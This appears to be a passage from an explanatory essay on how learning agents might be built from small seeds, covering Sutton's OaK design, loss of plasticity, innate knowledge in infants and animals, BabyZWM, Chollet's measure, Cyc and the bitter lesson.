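The robot then builds new features from the ones that proved useful. "A box is against my front" and "I am facing the wall" might help it form "the way to the plate is clear", which gives it another subproblem. All the steps run at the same time, and the agent tracks how useful everything is so it can discard what it doesn't need.

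Drescher's composite actions resemble options, but OaK adds a reward to judge which results are worth pursuing. Unlike ULEE, whose designers fixed the format of a goal, OaK would change its goals as its features changed. Sutton compares this to a baby who moves from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again.

Options make long plans manageable. An agent with four movements has about 10²⁴ possible sequences of 40 movements. An agent with ten options has only 1,000 possible sequences of three options, and each sequence may cover hundreds of movements.

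The robot can choose between options with a standard formula:

V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of situation s, r(s, o) is the reward the robot expects to collect while option o runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the chance that the option stops in situation s′. (This version leaves out the discount on later rewards.)

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for every second until it reaches the plate, where V is 0. A box may be blocking the way. Rolling straight ahead takes 10 seconds and has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, the robot gets stuck in a corner and needs another 40 seconds to escape and reach the plate. The value of this choice is −10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−40) = −30. Moving the box first takes 15 seconds, and the robot then reaches the plate in 10, for a value of −25. The robot should therefore move the box first, and it can work this out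 without simulating how its wheels turn.

Sutton therefore objects to calling a low-level physics simulator a world model. On this view, a good model should let an agent answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?", and it would be hopeless to try to answer that by predicting every movement along the way.

The hardest step is probably the first, building new features from old ones, which Sutton names as one of the problems researchers still have to solve. A robot with 1,000 features can form about 500,000 pairs of them, and most will be useless. The robot can't easily tell which pairs are worth keeping until it has learned an option and a model for them, which takes experience. DreamCoder had an exact test for what to add to its library, but only because people had given it tasks to solve.

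### General value functions

The models in OaK consist of predictions, and general value functions are a way to write them. A general value function answers a question about what will happen if the agent behaves in a certain way:

v(s) = E[ C₁ + γ(S₁)C₂ + γ(S₁)γ(S₂)C₃ + … ], starting from s and following policy π

C₁, C₂, … are the successive values of the signal that the agent predicts, and S₁, S₂, … are the situations it passes through. The function γ is 1 in situations where the agent should keep adding up these values and 0 where it should stop. If C is the reward and γ is a constant below 1, the formula gives the usual measure of long-term reward.

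Suppose the robot is predicting how much charge it will use if it rolls forward until it hits the wall. The policy is "roll forward", C is the charge used on each move, and γ is 0 at the wall and 1 everywhere else. The robot is on tile A, and tiles B and C lie between it and the wall. Leaving tile A uses 1 unit, leaving tile B uses 3 because it has a rug, and leaving tile C uses 1. The correct predictions are 5 units from tile A, 4 from tile B and 1 from tile C.

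The robot can learn these answers by correcting its estimate after every move:

v(s) ← v(s) + α[ C + γ(s′)v(s′) − v(s) ]

Here s′ is the next tile and α, the step size, sets how far each correction goes. With α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0, the robot's first two trips give:

| | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one trip | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After two trips | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
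| Right answer | 5 | 4 | 1 |

On the second trip, the estimate for A rises partly because the estimate for B has already risen. The robot never has to store a whole trip or wait until it reaches the wall. It can also learn many such predictions from the same stream of experience, including some about policies it follows only part of the time.

In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, Ring (2021) calls general value functions "forecasts" and proposes that all knowledge consists of predictions about one's own actions and perceptions. For example, "my keys are in my pocket" means that if I put my hand in my pocket, I will feel them there. An agent can check this kind of knowledge itself, whereas CYC, a huge collection of facts written by people, relied on website visitors to answer questions such as whether most canes are heavier than most bed pillows.

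Each forecast produces a number that other forecasts can predict. Ring works through an example with twelve layers. The lowest layer contains pixels, touch and force sensors, and a few actions. The highest layers correspond roughly to doorways, walls, rooms and floor plans. Ring thinks Drescher's schemas may not have been general enough to support so many layers.

This thought experiment makes a good case that predictions can express knowledge about rooms, but an agent would still have to find the right twelve layers among a vast number of useless ones. The claim that predictions can express *all* knowledge is doubtful. One of CYC's questions was whether the actor Frank Nelson appeared on "I Love Lucy", and Ring's approach would presumably turn this into a prediction about what someone would see in the old episodes. This is harder for a past event that left no trace.

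### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

An OaK agent would learn all its life, and ordinary neural networks are bad at this. They suffer from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills that most learners showed in the cart-pole task. For example, a robot might forget how to find the door after learning to push boxes. Networks can also lose plasticity, which means they get worse at learning anything new, even if they keep their old skills. OaK would be especially vulnerable because its options and models depend on features that a network has to keep learning.

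*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, *Nature*, 2024) measured the second problem. In the main experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. For each task, it went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so falling scores meant the network was learning less well.

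In the second experiment, a larger network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. The researchers kept training it on the old classes so that forgetting could not explain a poor result. They then compared the network with a fresh one trained on the same classes. In the other experiments, a simulated ant with eight joints learned to walk by reinforcement learning.

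| Experiment | Standard method | With continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of image classes | Up to 88% correct on early tasks; close to or below a simple linear network by the 2,000th | Best of all methods tested, with no lasting decline over 5,000 tasks |
| Growing set of classes | Better than a fresh network at first; 5% less accurate by the end | No loss of plasticity; 76.13% correct on all 100 classes |
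| Ant, friction changes every 2 million steps | Good until the first change, then worse and worse | Little or no loss |
| Ant, constant friction | Improved for about 3 million steps, then collapsed; failed every attempt after 20 million | Kept improving for all 50 million steps |

The last row is the most worrying for a robot. The ant's world stayed the same, but its behaviour changed, and this changed the data it learned from.

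In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to nearly all inputs, and others had become almost identical. The connection strengths, or weights, had often grown large. A network starts with small random weights, which give it many different units to build on, but ordinary training gradually reduces this variety.

### Continual backpropagation

Continual backpropagation restores some variety by replacing the least useful units as the network learns. It measures the usefulness u of each unit with a running average:

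u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of the unit's outgoing weights)

Here h is the unit's current output. If h is 0.5 and the outgoing weights are 0.2 and −0.4, the unit's latest contribution is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. When the algorithm replaces a unit, it gives the new one random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that it can't disturb what the network already does. This also gives the new unit a usefulness of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of steps. The algorithm replaces units slowly. In the experiment with 100 classes, it replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

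The evidence that standard networks lose plasticity is strong. Dohare and colleagues repeated the main experiments at least 30 times each and tried a wide range of settings. Several popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse. In another test, which used scrambled images of handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some.

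The conclusion that lasting deep learning requires a random element is less convincing. On the pairs of images, a network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks with only L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero and involves no randomness. On the growing set of classes, however, the standard method already included L2 regularisation and still lost plasticity. Small weights seem to be enough for some problems but not for others. The reinforcement learning results in the table also combine continual backpropagation with a little L2 regularisation, because continual backpropagation alone was very sensitive to its settings.

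None of these experiments tested whether a network remembers a skill it hasn't practised for a long time. Continual backpropagation might harm such skills. In the running average, a contribution made 500 steps ago has less than 1% of its original weight. If the robot has units that respond only on ramps, and it spends a month on flat floors, those units will look useless and the algorithm may replace them. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That may be true, but the 2024 results don't show it. At MIT, Sutton was more cautious about reliable continual learning, saying "we don't have it yet".

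### Progress since 2024

Researchers have since looked for loss of plasticity in language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a study by Liu and Mou that found the problem in a small language model trained on an artificial task. Another group proposed a method to prevent forgetting and loss of plasticity, and used it on models with more than a billion parameters. But they tested plasticity on only eight tasks, which may be too few for the problem to appear. *Can Scale Save Us* trains models of several sizes on a long series of tasks in ordinary language to test whether they lose plasticity and whether the onset depends predictably on model size.

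Sutton's group has also worked on step sizes. In OaK, each weight has its own step size, which the agent learns. The basic method, called IDBD, dates from 1992, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) gives the full algorithm. For a simple linear predictor with inputs xᵢ and prediction error δ, it updates the step size αᵢ of each weight as follows:

βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ, and αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

The quantity hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and θ is a small constant. The sign of δxᵢ is the direction in which the latest error would push the weight. The step size grows if recent changes went the same way, because the weight has been moving too slowly, and shrinks if the pushes keep reversing, because the weight has been changing too much. For example, with θ = 0.1, δxᵢ = 2 and hᵢ = 0.5, βᵢ rises by 0.1 and the step size grows by about 10.5%. With δxᵢ = −2, the step size shrinks by about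 9.5%.

IDBD should help a robot that can see a television showing static. An ordinary learning rule adjusts the weights for the screen's input after every error, even though the static predicts nothing. Because these adjustments go in random directions, IDBD tends to shrink the step sizes for those weights, while weights for useful sensors can keep learning quickly.

In 2026, Sutton and Javed extended the method to neural networks and called it NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in their tests, while the standard method learned the noise as well. This is a promising result for one component of OaK, but it doesn't show whether an agent can construct good features or plan with its own options.

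### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

On 19 July 2026, Sutton presented OaK at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. 胡 reports that Sutton considers the design complete in theory but admits nobody can build it yet. Sutton said artificial general intelligence might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

That month, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's algorithms as learning in real time without storing or replaying data. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. If the agent used every parameter ten times a second, it would have only two trillionths of a joule for each use. Fetching a number from an ordinary memory chip takes more energy than that, so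 the agent would probably have to leave most of its parameters unused at any moment or run on new kinds of hardware.

Oak Lab's first research post was about NetworkIDBD. The company does not appear to have published results from a complete OaK agent. Sutton told the MIT audience that the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason there were no large-scale examples.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe ("seed" here means a company's first major funding). In September it added six people it calls cofounders. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, worked on the search that produced the reinforcement learning rule Disco57, and will run the company's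 reinforcement learning research.

Huang and Lin wrote *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* for Sequoia, one of the company's investors. They describe the company's aim as a "superlearner" that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. This standard is stricter than the one in Silver and Sutton's essay, which counted AlphaProof as a success even though it had learned from human proofs. Silver also relies on much more computing power than Oak Lab hopes to need. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ineffable agreed in June to use Google's data centres, when it had no product. The company also appears to have published no research results, so outsiders can't yet judge whether its superlearner has learned anything that earlier systems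 could not.

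## What infants and animals need to be born with

Dupoux and colleagues point out that no animal begins life with a randomly connected nervous system. Sutton's ideal mind, by contrast, starts with nothing specific to the world. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists some abilities that seem to come from the wiring itself, such as mice responding to looming shapes and newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Evolution has acted as an outer optimisation loop on these natural seeds for hundreds of millions of years. Anyone who wants to build a small seed needs to know how much of this inherited structure a learner can do without.

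Some of what animals are born with is content, meaning facts or concepts. Rats, for example, have an innate fear of the smell of foxes (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The rest is machinery, such as an architecture, a learning rule or a bias in attention. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus begin to fire when the pup is in particular places, forming a map. The pups inherit the ability to make maps but have to learn the map of their own surroundings.

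A small amount of innate content can replace innate machinery. Newborn babies turn towards faces, and Dupoux and colleagues say this preference is little more than a liking for a dark T shape on a light background. A baby can learn almost nothing about people from the shape itself, but a baby who keeps looking at T shapes will see many faces and can learn the rest from them. A designer could easily give our workshop robot a similar detector.

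### Spelke's case for core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants inherit much more than this, including specialised systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at things. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used this method to test whether five-month-olds expect a hidden object to go on existing.

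Each infant watched a screen that swung like a drawbridge. It started flat on the table, rose, swung over to lie flat on the other side, and came back. The researchers repeated this until the infant got bored. They then put a box behind the screen, where the infant could see it until the rising screen hid it. In one test, the screen stopped when it reached the box, and in the other, it swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been.

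The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already seen it many times and the shorter swing was new. The researchers concluded that the infants knew the box was still there and that the screen couldn't pass through it. A control experiment with the box beside the screen, where it blocked nothing, supported this conclusion. Piaget had thought this understanding developed several months later, because younger infants don't search for hidden toys.

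Infants also seem to expect different things from objects and agents. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes experiments in which infants attributed goals to people but not to inanimate objects. They also attributed goals to unfamiliar objects that moved by themselves, so their idea of an agent apparently doesn't require a human body.

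Empiricists, who think that learning explains most of these abilities, question what looking times measure. Infants may look longer at a full swing because it involves more movement and they like watching movement. The control experiment was meant to rule this out, but later researchers disagreed about whether such controls work.

Critics also object that even if the infants really were surprised, they could have learned that things don't vanish. At ten waking hours a day, a five-month-old has had about 1,500 hours in which to learn this. Whether that is enough depends on the quality of the experience. According to Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, nativists assume that a newborn's visual experience is sparse and noisy, while empiricists think it has a rich structure in space and time. Looking times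 can't settle this dispute because they don't show where an expectation came from.

### How much fits in a genome

Whatever animals inherit has to fit in their genes. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome of about 100 million base pairs, which can carry up to two bits each, or 200 million bits in all. Its 302 neurons can form at most 302², or about 91,000, connections, so the genome has ample room to list them all.

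The human genome is too small to list every connection in the cortex. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the genome holds roughly 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections among the cortex's roughly 10¹⁰ neurons would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. That makes the list 100,000 to a million times too long. Anthony Zador, one of the researchers, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Genes must instead supply rules for growing connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size.

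A regular grid can't build a web, however. To find out whether short rules can also encode a skill, Shuvaev and colleagues used a small neural network as a genome for a larger one. Every neuron in the large network has a label of about ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network. The aim is to make this quantity small:

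J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀(G) is the large network's error before any training of its own, H(G) is the size of the genome G, and γ sets the penalty for a bigger genome. In practice, the researchers fixed the size and reduced the error. They trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to imitate its connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digits.

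| Task | Connections and other parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A randomly connected network gets about 10% right on either task. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold still played almost perfectly from its first game.

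Compression sometimes improved behaviour. A simulated cheetah that learned to run from a random start often ended up tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, which still earned plenty of reward. Cheetahs grown from a compressed genome ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these cheetahs adapted faster than ones with directly copied connections, which first had to unlearn tumbling or sliding. However, the genome was compressed only about fivefold.

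On CIFAR-10, a network grown from a genome initially performed better than a random one, but then improved at the same rate. When the task changed to reading house numbers, inheriting the first layers, which detect simple visual features, helped the network learn, and a compressed version of these layers worked better than a direct copy. Inheriting the last two layers, which were specific to the old categories, slowed learning.

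These experiments show that a short description can encode a complex skill, but finding the description took long training on that same skill. The designer of a general learner doesn't know its tasks in advance, so there is more reason to give it general features than finished abilities.

The genome also limits the size of the human seed. It holds 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, including the instructions for building organs other than the brain. That is still several thousand times more than the five pages of code that Sutton imagines, which would hold about 120,000 bits, so the human example doesn't show whether five pages would be enough.

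### Chicks and networks with the same view

Researchers can raise a chick in a room with only one object in it, which they can't do with a child. Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with display screens on two walls. For a week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks normally become attached to the first prominent thing they see, so each chick became attached to its object.

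In the second week, Wood showed this object on one wall and an unfamiliar one on the other, and recorded where the chick spent its time. The objects appeared from twelve ranges of viewpoints, eleven of them new to the chick. Turning an object could change its image more than swapping it for the other one did, so comparing images directly would not have been enough. The chicks recognised the familiar object from all the new viewpoints.

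This seems to support innate knowledge. To test that, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. They recorded 80,000 images of what a simulated chick saw as it moved around the chamber and turned its head. At ten images a second, this is a little over two hours of experience.

They used the images to train vision transformers, networks that split an image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. These networks have no built-in knowledge of objects, and don't even assume that neighbouring patches belong together. The training signal was time. If z_t is the network's internal description of the image at moment t, the loss is

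loss = −log { [exp(s(z_t, z_{t+1})/τ) + exp(s(z_t, z_{t+2})/τ)] / Σ exp(s(z_t, z_k)/τ) }

Here, s measures how similar two descriptions are, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss falls when images from the same 300 milliseconds get similar descriptions and other images get different ones. An object can't turn far in that time, so the network learns to describe slightly different views of it similarly.

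All the transformers matched the chicks or did better, though the smallest did worse than the larger ones. Untrained networks did worst, and scores rose steadily with the number of images. Convolutional networks, which do assume that neighbouring parts of an image belong together, beat the transformers by 7.3% with the same training signal. This assumption is a good example of simple innate machinery that helped recognition but was not necessary for it.

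To read out a network's answer, the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled images of both objects, in most tests from eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges. This gave the networks help that the chicks did not have, since the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object before the test. The networks still did about as well as the chicks when the labels came from only one viewpoint range, and they scored significantly above chance with no labels at all.

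Two hours of looking at one object contain enough information for a general learning rule to recognise it from new angles. This undermines the argument that chicks must have innate knowledge of objects because their experience is too limited, but it doesn't show that chicks learn the same way. The 2024 study by Pandey and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because networks that learned from successive views tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them, which would be odd if they had an innate grasp of shape in general.

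The comparison also leaves out some of what a chick inherits. A chick wants to be near its object, whereas the networks had no drives and learned from images collected in advance. A chick's brain also develops inside the egg for three weeks before it hatches. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) extends the comparison to simulated experience before birth.

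### Learning from a child's head camera

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network could learn about motion, depth, objects and simple physics from what young children see. Their network, BabyZWM, learned from 868 hours of video, roughly three months of waking life, recorded by cameras on the heads of 34 children aged from about five months to five years. Another version learned from 132 hours of video from one child, or about 13 waking days.

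BabyZWM learns by predicting. It receives one frame of video and a small part of another, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and has to fill in the rest of the second frame. Each frame consists of 1,024 square patches. The network sees all of the first frame, f₁, but only a random 10% of the patches in the second, f₂. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average squared error:

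θ* = arg min average of ‖f₂ − Ψ(f₁, visible patches of f₂)‖²

Ψ is the network's prediction. The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few visible patches of the second show how things have moved. When one patch shows that the corner of a book has shifted left, the network can predict the rest of the second frame only if it has learned that the whole book moves with the corner.

This knowledge is no use until something extracts it. Aw and colleagues do so by changing the input slightly and comparing the predictions before and after the change:

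1. For motion, they put a white dot on a point in the first frame and see where the dot turns up in the predicted second frame.
2. For depth, they do the same with simultaneous images from a left and a right camera. The closer a point is, the further the dot shifts.
3. For objects, they move one patch and ask the network to predict the rest. Whatever moves with the patch belongs to the same object.
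4. For physics, they show the network where a hand has moved to, and it predicts what happens to the things the hand was touching.

BabyZWM never trains on any of these tasks. The table gives results for the version with 170 million parameters.

| Ability | BabyZWM | Same network trained on about 7,000 hours of varied video | A strong alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: points located correctly, averaged over five levels of precision | 61.6% | 71.3% | 62.5% (DPFlow, trained on labelled motion) |
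| Depth: which of two points is further away | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100% (FoundationStereo, trained on labelled depth) |
| Objects: overlap with the true outline, from 0 to 1 | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.622 (SAM2, trained on outlines drawn by people) |
| Short physical events | 94% | 98% | 96% (V-JEPA2, scored differently) |

On depth, BabyZWM also beat several systems trained with labels, but it used two images and they used only one. FoundationStereo, which also used two, made no mistakes.

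The physics test used 100 pairs of photographs of a hand moving things on a table. It covered whether an object moves as a whole, what happens to things resting on each other, whether one object pushes another, and whether distant objects stay put. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. This criterion is lenient, since a blurred object in roughly the right place can pass. On a stricter scale, where 0 means predicting no change and 1 means predicting the outcome exactly, BabyZWM scored 0.77.

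The version trained on one child did about as well on most of the tasks. It also did about as well when trained on the clips only once, in order of the child's age and shuffled only within spans of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Many networks would forget earlier material under these conditions, so the result is encouraging for systems that must learn from a continuous stream.

### What made the difference

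Aw and colleagues also hid equal amounts of both frames during training. They tried a simpler way of extracting the answers as well, which picks the patch in the second frame whose internal description is most similar to that of a given patch in the first.

| Hidden during training | Extraction method | Motion | Depth | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the second frame only | Change the input and compare | 61.6% | 94.2% | 0.496 |
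| 90% of the second frame only | Match similar patches | 52.6% | 87.2% | 0.417 |
| 90% of both frames | Change the input and compare | 54.2% | 71.8% | 0.479 |
| 90% of both frames | Match similar patches | 34.4% | 69.5% | 0.379 |
| 45% of both frames | Change the input and compare | 48.2% | 73.8% | 0.213 |
| 45% of both frames | Match similar patches | 12.7% | 54.3% | 0.163 |

The last two rows describe the same trained network. On depth, matching patches does little better than the 50% expected from guessing, but changing the input shows that the network had learned something about depth. A designer could specify what to hide in a single line of code, yet that choice raised the depth score by more than 20 percentage points.

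The training objective matters less when data is plentiful and varied. Dupoux and colleagues cite 2025 work by Garrido and others as evidence that networks model physics better when they predict abstract features of a video instead of its pixels. V-JEPA2, which learns this way, got 96% of the physical events right after its standard training, but 37% when Aw and colleagues retrained the same design on the children's videos. A learner can therefore pick up simple physics from video without innate physics, but it needs a more carefully chosen learning rule to do so from a few months of a child's experience.

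### Architectural nativism

Aw and colleagues call their position a form of "architectural nativism", in which children inherit an architecture, a learning rule and a few programs for extracting answers, and learn everything else. Aw and colleagues argue that this inheritance is small enough to pass through the genomic bottleneck, and that their position is intermediate between Sutton's bitter lesson and Spelke's defense of strong innate knowledge.

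The extraction programs may be more than machinery. The program for objects treats whatever moves together as one thing, which is close to a principle that Spelke counts as core knowledge. BabyZWM learned which parts of a scene move together, but people supplied the rule that such parts form an object. Aw and colleagues reply that any system needs some instruction about what task to perform. They suggest that evolution may have wired these programs into the brain, or that children may learn them, but they haven't tested either idea.

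BabyZWM receives only two frames less than half a second apart, so it can't retain information about a box hidden behind a screen. Aw and colleagues therefore didn't test it for object permanence, which the drawbridge experiment tests in infants. The model also makes a single prediction, which becomes blurred when several outcomes are possible.

BabyZWM also doesn't act. The children in the recordings chose where to look, what to pick up and when to move closer, so their inherited interests in faces, hands and moving things helped to select the training data. The recordings also start at about five months, the age at which Baillargeon and colleagues tested their infants, and the single child's recordings start at nine months. If our workshop robot had BabyZWM's learning rule but rolled around at random, it might record 868 hours of video showing little except walls. Its seed would need some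 drive or attention bias to get useful video, and we can't infer from BabyZWM's success how large that part would have to be.

### A prior for language without any language

A child becomes fluent after hearing tens of millions of words, whereas a modern language model trains on tens of trillions. To study this gap, the BabyLM challenge limits language models to 10 or 100 million words, though winning entries train on them hundreds of times. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) instead gave a model better priors before training it on any language.

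They trained a network with 300 million parameters on sequences from randomly generated "languages". Each language is a small program with 8 to 32 connected units, which update their values from those of other units using randomly chosen equations and a little noise. Some units update at every step and others only every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, which creates connections between distant parts of the sequence. At each step, eight of the units determine the next byte (a number from 0 to 255). The sequences have no words or grammar, but they resemble real text in their statistics, such as how often common and rare symbols occur.

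The network never sees the same language twice, so memorising one is no help. It has to work out the current language from what it has read so far. The ideal prediction is

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, ℓ) × P(ℓ | text)

where the sum runs over all possible languages ℓ. If the text so far makes one language 90% likely and another 10%, and they give the letter "e" chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the prediction for "e" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The network doesn't calculate this sum, but training pushes its predictions towards the result.

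After 150 billion bytes of this training, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich froze the network's parameters and gave it Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Guessing every byte value with equal probability takes 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. It also compressed computer code, proteins, piano music and speech better than standard compression programs did.

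When given numerals, the network learned to count and to pick the larger of two numbers. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. People and young children show a similar pattern, which psychologists often take as a sign of an innate number sense. The pattern can evidently arise without one, though comparing written numerals differs from comparing collections of dots.

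A million bytes is only about 200,000 English words, and at that point the network still predicts Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models. Predicting bytes also falls far short of understanding what they mean. Real language did influence the seed, because the researchers chose their generator's final settings by how well the results carried over to natural language.

Even so, this is the smallest written seed in any of these studies relative to what it can learn. The generator and the training method take a few pages to describe, and running them produced 300 million parameters before the network received any real data. By the limit on closed programs, those parameters contain hardly more information than the description does, if the random numbers also come from a short program. A newborn system can therefore be large and well prepared even if people wrote very little of it, given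 enough computation before its first experience.

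## Built-in knowledge compared with learning from scratch

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave their network its priors through long computation on artificial languages. Designers can also write knowledge in directly, which is usually the quickest way for a simple robot. An engineer could give our workshop robot a distance sensor and a rule to stop whenever the sensor reads less than ten centimetres. The robot would then avoid most collisions from its first minute instead of learning from hundreds of them, and people could read the rule to find out why it had stopped.

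The drawbacks of built-in rules appear later. Someone has to write and maintain every rule, and a rule fails when its author's assumptions are wrong. For example, an infrared sensor may miss a glass door. Rules can also limit what the robot learns. A robot that always stops ten centimetres from an obstacle will never learn that boxes slide when pushed.

### Chollet's measure

It isn't fair to compare two learners only by how well they perform. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task with enough prior knowledge or training data. A chess program shows how well its programmers understood chess, or how many games it has played, but not how well it would learn something else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some subscripts, the measure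 is

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here w is the value placed on skill at a task, C is a possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. GD is generalisation difficulty, or how far the solution goes beyond what the training shows. P stands for priors and E for experience. *ARCLE* (2024) points out that the measure rises when a system overcomes more difficulty with fewer priors or less experience.

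Chollet counts only priors that help with the task. If K(S) is the length of the shortest program that solves it, and K(S | seed) is the length still needed once the seed is available, then

P = [K(S) − K(S | seed)] / K(S)

Suppose the shortest program for finding the charging plate takes 1,000 bits, and one robot's seed supplies 700 of them, so its P is 0.7. If it gets the rest from experience worth 0.2, and GD is 0.5, it scores 0.5/(0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.56, on this task. A second robot has a P of 0.1 and needs experience worth 0.6. With the same GD, it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.71. The second robot is the better learner by this measure, though it needed three times as much experience to reach the same skill.

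The workshop's owners might still prefer the first robot, since they care more about having a charged battery than about how intelligently the robot charges it. Nobody can calculate K exactly, so researchers can't calculate a system's exact score. The formula is most useful as a reminder to ask what each system started with and how much experience it had.

### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense by hand, was originally planned as a seed. In the early 1980s, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat had a program called Eurisko that could invent rules of thumb, but it repeatedly stopped producing good ones. Lenat blamed its lack of everyday knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, whose staff would write down facts that people rarely state, such as that parents are older than their children. Once Cyc contained enough of this knowledge, it was supposed to read books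 and learn the rest by itself.

Cyc's staff wrote their statements in a formal logical language so that the program could combine them into proofs. They soon had to handle statements that are true in one setting and false in another. For example, vampires don't exist in the real world, but Dracula is a vampire in fiction. The staff therefore divided the knowledge into contexts, each of which only had to be internally consistent. General-purpose logical inference was also too slow for so many statements, so the team added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules.

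By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained roughly 30 million statements and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build, or around $7 a statement. Companies and government agencies used it, and the Cleveland Clinic used it to find suitable patients for medical studies. Cyc could also show the steps behind an answer, an advantage in medicine.

Cyc never became able to learn most things by reading. Language models now answer the kind of everyday questions it was built for, without hand-written rules. This is strong evidence that common sense is too large to write by hand. It is weaker evidence against building in a few general principles, because Cyc's staff were mostly adding facts, and its learning methods stayed weak no matter how many facts they added.

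### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, historically, building researchers' knowledge into a system has helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress has then levelled off, and the knowledge may even get in the way. Eventually, he says, someone else does much better with a general method that uses far more computing power. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

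His examples cover several decades. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search combined with self-play succeeded at Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

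The argument depends on computation getting cheaper. Suppose built-in knowledge reduces the computation a task needs by a factor of ten, and the price of computation halves every two years. After 2 × log₂ 10 years, or about 6.6 years, the general method will cost what the specialised one does now. If the specialised method can't use extra computation, the general one will then overtake it.

Sutton also argues that the world is too complicated for designers to find simple accounts of space, objects or other agents and build them in, so they should build in only the methods for finding such things. He wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", and his OaK design follows from this.

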